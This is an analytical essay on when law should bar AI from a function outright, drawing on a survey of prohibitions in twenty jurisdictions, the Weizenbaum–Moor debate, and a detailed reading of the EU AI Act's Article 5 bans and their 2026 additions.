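# When AI should be excluded from a function entirely: the grounds for categorical prohibitions

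## What it means to exclude AI from a function

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) govern how it performs a task, but a smaller number exclude it from the task altogether. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial plants safe, marks AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at the three strictest of its four safety integrity levels.

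A *function* is a task, such as deciding a benefits claim or shutting down a reactor, that stays the same whoever or whatever performs it. A *categorical exclusion* is a rule that bars AI from a function regardless of how well it performs or what safeguards it has. A *conditional permission* is a rule that allows AI in a function if the system and the people running it meet stated requirements, such as accuracy tests or record-keeping. The difference matters most when someone has a better system, because better test results are a reason to allow it under a conditional permission but not under a categorical exclusion.

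The boundary between exclusion and conditional permission is less clear than these definitions suggest, because the same rule can be worded as "no, unless" or "yes, if". A workable test is whether a developer could meet the condition by improving the system or adding safeguards. If so, the rule is a conditional permission, whatever it is called. If the condition concerns the purpose or circumstances of the use, such as a search for a kidnapped child, the rule is still an exclusion, but a narrower one. Many real rules include both kinds of condition.

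An exclusion in the full sense also leaves the function for someone else to perform. A police officer, for example, may still form a view about who is likely to offend when AI is barred from doing so. By contrast, a ban on using AI to manipulate people into harming themselves does not leave the manipulation to humans, since nobody should do it. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Joseph Weizenbaum agreed on little else, but both held that computers should not do a task that people should not do at all (Weizenbaum, 1976, *A Response to John McCarthy*). Bans on such tasks need only a reason against the task itself. The harder cases are those where the task is legitimate, perhaps necessary, and the objection is only to AI performing it.

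### Rules that look like exclusions

Human oversight is probably the most common source of confusion. A system with a *human in the loop* cannot act until a person authorises the action, while a system with a *human on the loop* acts by itself but a person can intervene to stop it. Both arrangements are usually conditions on a permitted use. For example, an insurer may let software propose payouts as long as a clerk signs each one, then stop requiring the signature for small sums once the software has a good record.

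A human-in-the-loop rule is a categorical exclusion of small scope if no track record could justify relaxing it. It bars AI from the authorising step and leaves the rest of the function open. The Biden–Xi statement reads most naturally as a rule of this kind. Whether such a rule has any effect depends on the person in the loop. Under *nominal human control*, a person formally decides but in practice approves what the system proposes, so the rule can stay in force while the system does the excluded work.

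Excluding AI from a function is also different from limiting what a model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability prohibitions, which concern what a system can do regardless of its use, from use prohibitions, which concern a particular application regardless of capability. An exclusion from a function is a use prohibition. A court may refuse to let a model decide cases even if the model drafts flawless judgments, without requiring anyone to reduce that ability. The two kinds of prohibition also call for different enforcement, because an evaluator can test for a forbidden capability before release, whereas a forbidden use occurs only once somebody deploys the system.

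Schwab and colleagues identify another type, the outcome prohibition, which bans a harmful result regardless of design or intent. A law against racial discrimination in lending, for example, applies to both biased loan officers and biased programs. A program that does not discriminate complies with that law, but excluding AI from lending would prohibit the program anyway.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

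Using this scheme, Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Their sample covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, so the counts leave out the United States and China. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, with a cut-off of 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task) or a recognised sub-class of it, or responded to risks specific to such models.

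The team by default took one record per section from these, splitting a section only in specified circumstances. A clause in an unpassed bill or a voluntary guideline counts as much as a clause in a statute. Schwab and colleagues warn that such totals show where rules are dense, not where obligations are strong.

So when governments forbid something about general-purpose AI, they mostly forbid uses, and an exclusion is a prohibition on a use. But not all 90 of these prohibitions are exclusions, because only 39 of the full 127 are absolute bans. The rest are conditional or only restrict an activity, and some are closer to oversight rules. India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines, for instance, address the loss of control over AI by requiring human approval for critical autonomous actions. Only three of the 127 concern AI displacing judges, although judging has been the standard example in philosophical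 writing on the subject since the 1970s.

The survey also has large gaps. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security, partly because states often do not publish their rules there, so the count omits nuclear command. They found no prohibitions on autonomous control of critical infrastructure, which is roughly the civilian area that functional safety standards cover. The figures are best taken as evidence of how civilian regulators draft rules, and they provide little information about how often states keep AI out of a function by other means.

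### The four parts of an exclusion

Anyone drafting an exclusion has to decide which AI systems it covers, which step of the function it bars them from, which exceptions it allows and how binding it is. If the drafter leaves one of these questions open, someone else usually decides it later, often the party the rule was meant to constrain.

Excluding AI from a function first requires deciding which systems count as AI. The term might or might not include a scoring formula in a spreadsheet, or a rule-based program that has worked without trouble since the 1980s. Legislators often leave this vague. Of the twenty binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped, fifteen impose obligations without defining the class of general-purpose AI they apply to, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do define it. Most jurisdictions with definitions use a written description to determine which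 systems are covered. Only the European Union and South Korea add a capability trigger and a power to designate particular models. A numerical threshold leaves less room than a description to argue that a given product isn't covered, but it can include or miss systems for reasons unrelated to the function at stake.

The effect of excluding AI from a function depends on which steps the exclusion covers. A program handling a benefits claim can inform the official by summarising the file, recommend a refusal, decide the claim, or execute the decision by stopping the payment. A rule that bars AI only from deciding still allows the other three. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, while in the broad sense it also includes investigating and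 evaluating the options. If a rule reserves the decision to a person only in the narrow sense, a machine can do all the investigating and evaluating, and the person picks from what it delivers. Moor wrote that computers were already making part of the decision on whether to launch missiles.

Exceptions can narrow a rule to very little or exempt a whole sector from it. Schwab and colleagues classify 90 percent of the European Union's prohibitions as conditional, and the AI Act does not apply at all to systems that providers market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Jurisdictions with only two or three prohibitions, such as Peru and Singapore, almost always write them as absolute. This does not necessarily reflect stronger conviction, because conditional bans tend to come from administrative regimes with a supervisor who can apply the conditions, and a short criminal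 provision or an ethics charter does not provide one.

How strongly a prohibition binds depends on its wording, its legal status and the chance that someone will notice a breach, and it can be strong in one respect but weak in another. European and Brazilian prohibitions mostly use "shall not". Japanese and Taiwanese ones more often say that an actor "must" take certain precautions, so the actor complies by taking them even if the harm still occurs. Several other governments write "should". About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law. Yet 27 of the 39 absolute bans name no mechanism for detecting a breach, a markedly higher share than among conditional bans, so an absolute ban may be easier to break unnoticed even though it is stricter on paper. Schwab and colleagues attribute this gap to the use of criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing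 or reputational pressure and don't require anyone to monitor compliance.

### Weizenbaum: tasks that computers ought not to be given

The four parts describe an exclusion without giving a reason for having one. Two texts from the 1970s still supply the basic options.

Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote ELIZA, a conversation program, in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning what users typed into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Its argument has aged better than most criticism of AI from that period because it does not depend on computers being stupid. The rough summary that follows draws on the book's key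 passage and on his reply to McCarthy's hostile review.

1. Nobody can put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and present ignorance is no basis for claims about what it can never do.
2. An intelligence acquires its knowledge through its experience of the world, which Weizenbaum calls its socialisation, and a computer's socialisation necessarily differs from a human being's.
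3. A computer's intelligence must therefore remain alien to human intelligence across a certain range of human affairs, however powerful it becomes.
4. Deciding court cases and making psychiatric judgments lie within that range.
5. In such matters it is not enough for a decision to be correct. It must also rest on a basis that people should be willing to accept, and an alien basis is not one.

Weizenbaum concludes that people ought not to give computers these tasks. He concedes that a computer may sometimes reach "correct" decisions in them, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). His argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which he asserts more than he argues for.

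The same passage ends with a weaker claim that readers tend to conflate with the rest. Since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, Weizenbaum writes, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" limits this objection to computers that lack wisdom, whereas the objection to their alien basis for decisions would apply however much they improved.

Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy also makes a separate argument about psychotherapy. McCarthy could see no objection to a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the question is what harm comes with the cure. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do far too much harm to human culture. This objection concerns what the therapy does to the patient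 and depends little on the quality of the machine's judgments.

Moor made the most damaging objection three years later. Weizenbaum treats the computer as an outsider to human affairs, and Moor replies that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A foreign physician may treat a tribe's members better than any of them could, and a computer that never gets a bacterial infection may be very good at treating one. Moor also finds the word "bases" ambiguous between the computer's internal operation and the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum has not shown that people must reject either. Moor says computers may never support a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, but it is not a necessary truth that they never will.

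This seems right as an objection to "always and necessarily," but it is weaker against the fifth premise. Weizenbaum had already granted that the computer might decide correctly, so further proof of its competence does not answer him. The physician example also favors Moor more than it first appears to, because a foreign physician has still been ill and afraid and expects to die, and bacteria respond to a drug whether or not the prescriber shares any of this. Sentencing a person to prison may be different. The dispute comes down to Moor's assumption that nothing about a decision-maker matters beyond the quality of its decisions and of the reasons it gives, while Weizenbaum assumes that something else does.

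Weizenbaum's position is also hard to apply, because it gives no reliable way to tell which tasks should be protected. He proposed rejecting work that ought to disgust any civilised person, and work with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", as the writer Stephen Downes quotes him. His example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, now an ordinary feature of telephones. He foresaw that governments would use it to eavesdrop, but few people today would say that developers should never have built it.

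### Moor: competence and its one exception

Moor first claims that computers make decisions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula whose weights it adjusted through play, and eventually beat a champion. Moor counts this as deciding in the broad sense. One objection is that people merely use such programs to decide. Moor answers that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. An exclusion is a rule about power, so denying that machines have the ability to decide does not justify it.

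Moor's next premise is that how well a computer makes any kind of decision is an empirical question. Betting on horses has clear standards, so a long enough record of wins and losses settles how good the bettor is, but the standards for grading essays are fuzzy, so the assessor must look at the justifications. Moor's example is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, specialists found its recommendations acceptable 75 percent of the time, though even they disagreed about the right treatment in some cases. Moor thinks that knowing a program's inner workings helps in practice, but that good enough performance can show its competence without that knowledge.

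Competence alone does not determine who should decide. Moor considers three maxims that would restrict computers further and rejects each by counterexample. One would bar computers from any decision that humans want to make themselves, but if a computer diagnosed illness far better than doctors, the lives saved would outweigh the satisfaction of deciding. Another would bar them from decisions that humans make more competently, but it could be right to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people dangerous or deadening work.

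The last maxim, that computers should never make a decision humans cannot override, is the closest to current policy. Moor imagines a world in which computers drive and accidents become much rarer, except when passengers seize the controls. He thinks it would be better to remove the override in that world. If he is right, even a human on the loop is a safeguard that should be judged by its results.

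Under the instrumental test that remains, people should use a computer where doing so better serves human goals and values. The exception, which follows from this test, is that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are or how to rank them. People judge consequences by those goals and values, and by definition there is no further standard for judging a choice of them. People also want computers to work for human ends. Moor adds that computers bear no moral or legal responsibility, so people have a continuing duty to ask how a system's competence has been demonstrated and why using it is better than leaving the decision to a person. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

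Moor says his exception would not limit computers very much. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone could apply it at all. Johnson argues that values are intertwined in the decisions computers make, so people cannot delegate the decisions and keep the values for themselves. MYCIN, for example, recommended drugs, which requires weighing the chance of a cure against the risk of harming the patient's kidneys, and so prioritizing some values over others. A strict reading of Moor's exception would bar programs of this kind, which he offers as a success, while a loose reading would bar only an explicit choice of humanity's ultimate ends, which hardly anyone proposes to delegate.

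Moor could reply that people set the priorities and the program only applies them. This reply works for checkers, where Samuel's program tuned its own formula, but a person had set the goal of winning and every game tested whether the program met it. It works less well when standards are fuzzy. A program that learns from thousands of past decisions how to trade cure against harm may end up with priorities that no person chose or even wrote down. The objection does not refute the exception, but defenders of the exception still need to say at which step, and in how much detail, people must choose the priorities.

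### Performance-based and principle-based grounds

The *ground* for an exclusion is the reason someone gives for it. A ground is *performance-based* if it would no longer apply once AI became good enough at the function, or once someone could show that it was. Grounds that would still apply if AI performed the function perfectly are *principle-based*.

Weizenbaum's remark about wisdom is performance-based because it concerns what computers can do now. Moor's insistence on tested competence is also performance-based, and that ground can lapse without any change in the machine, once a trial shows that it is competent. Weizenbaum's claim about alien bases is principle-based because, in his view, even a perfect ruling would come from the wrong kind of judge. Moor's reservation of basic goals and values for humans is also principle-based, but for a different reason. Nobody could certify that a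 computer had chosen ultimate goals perfectly, because those goals are the standard by which the choice would have to be judged.

Weizenbaum's argument about psychotherapy is harder to classify. It meets the test for a principle-based ground because, in his view, even a program that relieved every symptom would teach patients to see themselves as objects. But that is a prediction about patients, which researchers could check by studying people who have used such programs, and it could turn out to be false however well the programs perform.

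The two kinds of ground can work together in one procedure. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Na Young Ahn (2026) proposes that an assessor first exclude every use that fails a minimum rights constraint, then compare the remaining options on performance and other criteria. High accuracy cannot reverse an exclusion. The proposal is conceptual and untested. Ahn says the constraints need an independent justification, and this is now the difficult part, since someone who thinks Moor was right about judges will not accept "no machine judges" as a constraint.

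The wording of a rule does not show which kind of ground it rests on. A legislature may enact an absolute ban because current systems make too many mistakes, but never mention mistakes in the text. If the systems then improve, the ban remains in force without its original reason, and its supporters have to repeal it or find a different ground.

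## Prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a useful source of grounds for prohibition because its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give reasons for banning certain uses. The bans are in Article 5, and the original ones have applied since 2 February 2025. A much larger class of "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, is lawful if the companies involved meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Since high-risk uses are permitted on these conditions, any categorical exclusions in the Act would be in Article 5.

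Each ban in Article 5 applies only if all of its conditions are met. A use that fails even one is often classed as high-risk instead. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition with examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets it. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the bans because it believes that violating them interferes with other people's freedom more than any other breach of the Act, and because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

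The eight original prohibitions, lettered as in Article 5(1), cover:

- (a) manipulating or deceiving people so that their behaviour changes and significant harm follows or is likely to;
- (b) exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or social and economic situation, with the same result;
- (c) social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or character, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did;
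- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime, solely from a profile or personality traits;
- (e) building face recognition databases by collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- (f) inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
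- (h) identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions.

Points (d), (f) and (h) come closest to full exclusions, because they bar AI from work that people may still do. For example, a manager may still notice that an employee is angry, and a police officer may still recognise a face in a crowd.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

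Point (f) bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that infers emotions in a workplace or an educational institution, unless the system has a medical or safety purpose.

The European Commission interprets point (f) as covering only emotion inference from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice or gait. Point (f) does not state this limit, but the Commission applies it to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's mood from how she types, but not from what she writes. This gap is probably large, because language models are good at detecting tone and may let an employer identify unhappy employees from their writing alone.

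Physical states do not count as emotions, so a system may warn a pilot who is getting tired. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, as long as the software does not infer that they are happy. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include job applicants and volunteers. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in customers, but not in staff.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify, and neither does general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression. An employer could measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not then use the data to judge that person's performance.

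Recital 44 gives two main reasons for the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. First, the legislators had serious concerns about the science, which they considered limited in reliability, lacking in specificity and limited in generalisability. A facial expression is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually make it, and a specific sign if people who are not angry seldom do. It is generalisable if both hold across cultures and situations. Second, the legislators thought the technology intrusive, especially where one side has power over the other, as employers and schools do.

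The European Commission cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They found people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can accompany different emotions.

This evidence is about faces more than software. A program could detect every scowl and still be wrong about who is angry, so better image recognition alone would not remove the objection. A system that also used voice, heart rate and knowledge of the situation might do better, and a seven-year-old review of facial movements cannot rule that out.

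The ban on emotion recognition seems to rest mainly on a power imbalance, since employees and students are in a weak position to refuse. Unreliability does not explain why the ban is limited to them. The software is presumably no more accurate on customers than on cashiers, yet according to the European Commission, the ban does not stop a supermarket from using it, with safeguards, to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, but does stop it from tracking whether its employees are happy. The medical exception would also be odd if unreliability were the main worry, although the Commission partly answers this by requiring certified medical devices for therapeutic uses. The power imbalance would remain if the software became accurate, and an employer who could really tell which employees resented a new policy would have more power over them than one who was guessing.

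### Predicting crime from a profile

Point (d) bans selling, supplying or using an AI system to assess, solely from profiling or personality traits, the risk that a particular person will commit a criminal offence. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. The legislators understood "traits" loosely, and their examples in recital 42 include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

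The reason for this ban is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, which the European Commission connects to the presumption of innocence. This ground is principle-based. Even if a model could predict from debts and car ownership, with near-perfect accuracy, who would commit fraud next year, the people it identified would not have done anything yet. The Commission also says that historical crime data may carry biases into new predictions and may leave out important facts about the individual. That concern is performance-based, but the ban can be justified without it.

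The ban is difficult to apply mainly because of the word "solely". A police force cannot escape it by adding a token extra variable, because the Commission expects any other element to be real, substantial and meaningful. The Act expressly exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

Two of the European Commission's examples illustrate the limits of this ban. A police force breaks it by predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. But a judge deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial may consult a risk tool trained on data that include age group, social behaviour, income and employment status, along with criminal histories in similar cases. The inputs overlap a good deal, and the main difference is that the person before the judge is already accused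 of a serious offence. The ban therefore restricts when the authorities may use a prediction about someone more than it restricts the data behind the prediction.

The word "already" suggests that the facts have to come before the prediction. Another of the Commission's examples relaxes this order by allowing a system that picks out suspicious behaviour in a crowd, provided that a person meaningfully reviews the classification before anyone acts on it. Here the system finds the facts and the human assessment comes afterwards. If the reviewer approves nearly everything the system flags, human control is only nominal. The Commission does ask for reviewers with the competence and authority to question the output, but conditional permissions normally contain the same kind of requirement on how people use a system.

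Several kinds of crime prediction fall outside the ban because they do not meet one of its conditions. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen does not assess a person, although it can come within the ban if the police add a neighbourhood's score to a resident's profile. The ban also generally excludes predictions about companies and predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. It does not cover a business that profiles customers to protect its own financial interests, unless the law or the police have given that business the task of predicting crime.

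### Live identification by the police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, voices or other features with a database. The ban in point (h) applies only when someone uses such a system in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Because the ban covers only use, companies can still sell these systems in the EU.

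According to recital 32, live identification can affect the private life of a large part of the population, make people feel under constant surveillance and deter them from joining assemblies. The recital adds that technical errors can lead to biased results and that police act on a live match immediately, with little opportunity to check or correct it.

The three exceptions allow police to search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The crimes must be on a list in the Act's Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The European Commission describes a sequence of further requirements:

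1. The member state must pass a law that permits the use for one or more of these aims. Without such a law, the ban has no exceptions in that country.
2. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they may register it afterwards.
3. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use and limit it in time, area and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
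4. The police may look only for specifically targeted people, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.
5. The police must report each use to the market surveillance authority (the body that enforces the Act) and to the data protection authority.

One authority approves the search and somebody else must check the match, so there is human-in-the-loop control at two points. However, neither can approve a search for an aim that is not on the list.

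### A borderline case: the festival

In one of the European Commission's examples, police use a mobile camera at the entrances to a busy city festival to film people as they walk past, and compare their faces with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences.

The visitors are not presenting themselves for identification, so the system counts as remote. The police are using it, and it works in real time because the comparison happens as people walk in. The festival is open to an indefinite number of people, which makes it publicly accessible even if the organisers sell tickets. Looking for wanted people is law enforcement. All five conditions hold, so the police need an exception.

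The only plausible exception is the one for suspects. Annex II lists drug trafficking, but the only sexual offences it lists are rape and those involving the sexual exploitation of children. The larger problem is that the police have no indication that anyone on the watchlist will come. They are scanning everybody in the hope of finding someone, which the Commission concludes is not allowed.

The answer changes with fairly small changes to the facts:

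- The police have a photograph of one man, wanted for drug trafficking under a European Arrest Warrant, and reason to believe he will attend. This may be lawful, if national law provides for it and the authority approves.
- They have a photograph of one burglar and equally good reason to expect him. This is unlawful, because ordinary burglary is not on the list.
- They record the entrances and search the footage after the crowd has gone home. This is outside the ban, because it is not in real time.
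- The organisers run the same system for themselves, to keep out people they have barred. This is outside the ban too, because it is not law enforcement, though data protection law may still forbid it.

None of these answers depends on how accurately the software recognises faces. Better software or added safeguards would not make the original watchlist search lawful, so point (h) is an exclusion under the test in the previous section, though a narrow one. Accuracy matters only once an exception applies, when the police must describe it in their impact assessment and national law may set a minimum.

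### The two prohibitions added in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, added two prohibitions to Article 5(1) that have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, for example for criminal investigators or people testing whether a system complies with the ban.

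The legislators were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images. They describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women, and argue that AI enables such abuse at scale. Like the ban on manipulation, these bans are meant to stop something nobody should do, with or without AI.

Whether a company breaks the new rules can depend on its safeguards. Under paragraph 1a, which the European Union inserted in Article 5, selling or supplying a system is banned if the system is intended to produce such material. It is also banned if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. A person or organisation using a system breaks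 the rule only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

The new prohibitions therefore allow developers to release a general image generator if it has adequate filters. The legislators say expressly that they do not want to stop developers from building the technical capability. They also leave room for apps intended to make intimate images of real people, but expect these apps to have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Point (bb) makes no allowance for consent, and a system intended to produce child abuse material is unlawful whatever filters it has, unless a legal defence applies.

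The standard for safeguards can also become stricter over time. According to the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. As filtering methods improve, a lawful product could therefore become unlawful without any change in its design. By contrast, technical progress would tend to relax a performance-based ban.

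### Which grounds depend on accuracy

The table below sorts all ten prohibitions by the main grounds the legislators and the Commission give. The labels are simplifications, since the legislators hold that every practice in Article 5 violates EU values, including human dignity. "Accuracy" means that the system works as its makers say, without errors or bias.

| Point | Practice | Main stated ground | Would the ground lapse with accuracy? |
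|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulation and deception | Manipulation | No |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Manipulation, power imbalance | No |
| (c) | Social scoring | Dignity, unfair treatment | Mostly not |
| (d) | Crime prediction from a profile | Dignity, presumption of innocence | No |
| (e) | Indiscriminate collection of faces | Surveillance | No |
| (f) | Emotion recognition at work and in education | Unreliability, power imbalance | Only unreliability |
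| (g) | Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Dignity, discrimination | No |
| (h) | Live identification by police | Surveillance, with error as a further reason | Only the part about error |
| (ba) | Non-consensual intimate material | Dignity, sexual abuse | No |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | Dignity, rights of the child | No |

None of the Act's prohibitions rests on unreliability alone. Technical progress could most weaken the case for the ban on emotion recognition, because legislators relied so heavily on doubts about the science. A company with a well-validated system could reasonably ask them to reconsider the ban. They would then have to defend it on the grounds of power imbalance and intrusion, which they could do.

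For some of the other prohibited practices, greater accuracy strengthens the objection. A system that manipulates people more effectively does more harm, and a face recognition network that never makes a mistake is a better surveillance tool than one that often does.

The ban on social scoring is less clear-cut. It applies when data come from an unrelated context or when the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, and the European Commission repeatedly asks whether the data are relevant to the purpose. If an insurer proved that late library returns predict car accidents, it could use that evidence to argue that the two contexts are related. The Commission does not explicitly accept this argument, and its examples of prohibited practices include an insurer using unrelated financial data from a bank to set life insurance premiums. Still, better statistics can broaden what counts as "relevant".

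### Why reversibility does not decide what is banned

Article 7(2) of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider before it adds a new use to the high-risk list in Annex III. The criteria include the severity of the possible harm, the system's autonomy, whether the people affected are in a weak position or can opt out, and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The legislators added that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Most of the harms the Act addresses are of these kinds, so the reversibility criterion is less selective than it looks.

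Article 5 does not set out a checklist of criteria for its bans, and none of them depends on whether the harm can be reversed. An employer that violates the ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions has still broken the law if it deletes the record the same afternoon. By contrast, the Act allows AI that helps run a water supply as a high-risk use, even though it could cause deaths.

The AI Act includes reversibility among the criteria for changing its high-risk list, but it sets no criteria for changing its bans. This is partly because Article 7 lets the Commission change the high-risk list by itself, so the legislators had to tell it what to consider. They kept the power to change the bans and did not need to bind themselves to criteria. Reversibility is also better suited to conditions than to bans, because it comes in degrees and a developer can often improve it by adding an appeal,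 a delay or a backup. Most of the bans concern what one party does to another, such as manipulating people or judging them for crimes they have not committed, and a good appeals procedure would not change that.

Reversibility is still a secondary consideration in some of the bans. The limited opportunity to correct a live match was one reason for point (h), and the European Union mentions lasting psychological harm among its reasons for the 2026 additions.

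### What the bans leave out, and who enforces them

The Act's exemption for military, defence and national security systems also applies to the prohibitions in Article 5. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, regardless of who carries it out. The European Commission gives the example of a private operator that falls outside the Act when it uses live identification to gather intelligence for a national intelligence agency. The Act applies if the police use the same system to investigate crime.

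Preventing terrorism is a matter of both law enforcement and national security, so a government could have its intelligence service carry out a search that its police could carry out only with prior authorisation. The Court of Justice has held that states cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but it leaves them to define their essential security interests. Ireland and Denmark also have opt-outs that may exempt them from some of the law enforcement bans.

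Article 112 requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can change it. The European Union referred to this review when it added points (ba) and (bb) in 2026, about two years after adopting the Act. The process could also remove a ban whose ground no longer applied, but the 2026 amendment only added to the list.

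The highest fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. EU institutions face at most €1.5 million. According to the European Commission, each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. This is a weakness in points (d) and (h), because the police are the main users of crime prediction, and the ban on live identification directly targets only the police and bodies acting for them.

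For the first six months of the bans, until 2 August 2025, the Act provided neither fines nor market surveillance authorities, although people could already ask a national court to stop a prohibited practice. Those authorities can now act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

In July 2026 the European Union acknowledged that member states had been late in setting up the national authorities, and gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay presumably affected the bans too, since the same authorities enforce them. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms. That should cover many of the products that points (ba) and (bb) apply to. The AI Office can inspect premises, order changes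 and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions on breaches.

### Do the exceptions empty the bans?

Article 5 is open to the criticism that its conditions and exceptions leave little for it to ban. Much of the evidence comes from the European Commission's own examples. In one of them, the police may not scan shoppers' faces for a shoplifter or ask a shopping mall to do it for them, but the Act does not stop the mall from doing it for itself.

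In another example, someone organised a street protest without notifying the authorities, an offence carrying at most six months in prison. The Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit the police from finding this person by running face recognition on recorded footage. Yet the legislators banned live identification partly because it deters people from assembling, and a protester who expects the police to search the footage later has much the same reason to stay at home.

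Uses that narrowly miss a ban usually count as high-risk, but the 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For now, emotion recognition aimed at customers is subject to neither the ban nor most of the requirements that legislators intended to apply instead.

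The reply is that a ban also interferes with rights and must be proportionate. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, states must protect life as well as privacy. A rule that stopped the police from looking for a kidnapped child when they knew roughly where the kidnapper was driving would be hard to defend. In recital 33, the legislators therefore allowed live identification only where strictly necessary for a substantial public interest that outweighs the risks. The European Union similarly argues that the 2026 bans are lawful limits on free expression and business because they are closely tailored.

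This is convincing for the three exceptions in point (h), which are specific and require prior authorisation, but much less so for the gaps created by the definitions. The European Commission also lists a hotel's use of live face recognition to greet VIP guests as outside the ban, and no weighty public interest explains why this is allowed. The hotel is outside the ban because the legislators confined point (h) to law enforcement, so any protection for its guests has to come from other law.

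Other laws sometimes prohibit uses of face recognition that Article 5 does not. The Commission reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket against using it to prevent shoplifting, and that a French court rejected a trial of it in two schools. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found the use of face recognition to identify a protester disproportionate. Police in the EU who searched recorded footage for such a protester might therefore comply with Article 5 and still violate human rights law.

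## Safety integrity levels and the limits of testing software

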